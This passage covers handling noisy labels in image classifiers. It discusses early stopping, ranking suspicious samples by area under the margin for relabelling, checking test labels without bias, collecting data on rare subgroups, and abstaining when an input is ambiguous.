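When some training labels were wrong, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation images improved detection with almost all the scores. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, choosing the most accurate checkpoint did not recover the better detector found midway through training. Late in training, a network memorises wrong labels as well as unusual images, so builders with unreliable labels have a stronger reason to stop early.

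Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got better results with the Mahalanobis distance when they computed the class averages from the large training set with noisy labels than from a small validation set with correct labels. GRAM did slightly better when its statistics came from the validation set.

### What to do with each kind

Wrong labels are best corrected by checking the most suspicious samples first. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the 2,000 samples with the lowest area under the margin (AUM) include 700 of them. Checking those 2,000 finds 700 errors, while checking 2,000 random samples would find about 40. Deleting all 2,000 unchecked would also remove 1,300 correctly labelled samples, many of them probably rare and useful.

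Test labels need more care, because if someone checks just the samples that the network gets wrong, corrections can only raise its measured accuracy. Checking a random selection of the answers marked correct as well shows how often the network agrees with a wrong label.

It helps to collect more samples of rare subgroups that matter to users. Random collection is slow, since finding one example of a subgroup that makes up one in 10,000 inputs takes about 10,000 new samples on average. Searching unlabelled data for inputs similar to the known examples is usually more practical. Meanwhile, the system can abstain on inputs it recognises as belonging to these subgroups.

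If the features are too weak, try a stronger network or better pretraining before collecting more of what the training set already has.

When the input lacks detail, the system should request a better one if possible and abstain if not. When several labels are valid, it can return all of them or pass the input to a person. Forcing the network to be confident in one label would only hide the uncertainty.

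Correctly labelled samples that the network has memorised, or that it occasionally forgets and relearns, are best left as they are. They may help the network with similar inputs, and there is no good evidence that extra training on them improves accuracy.
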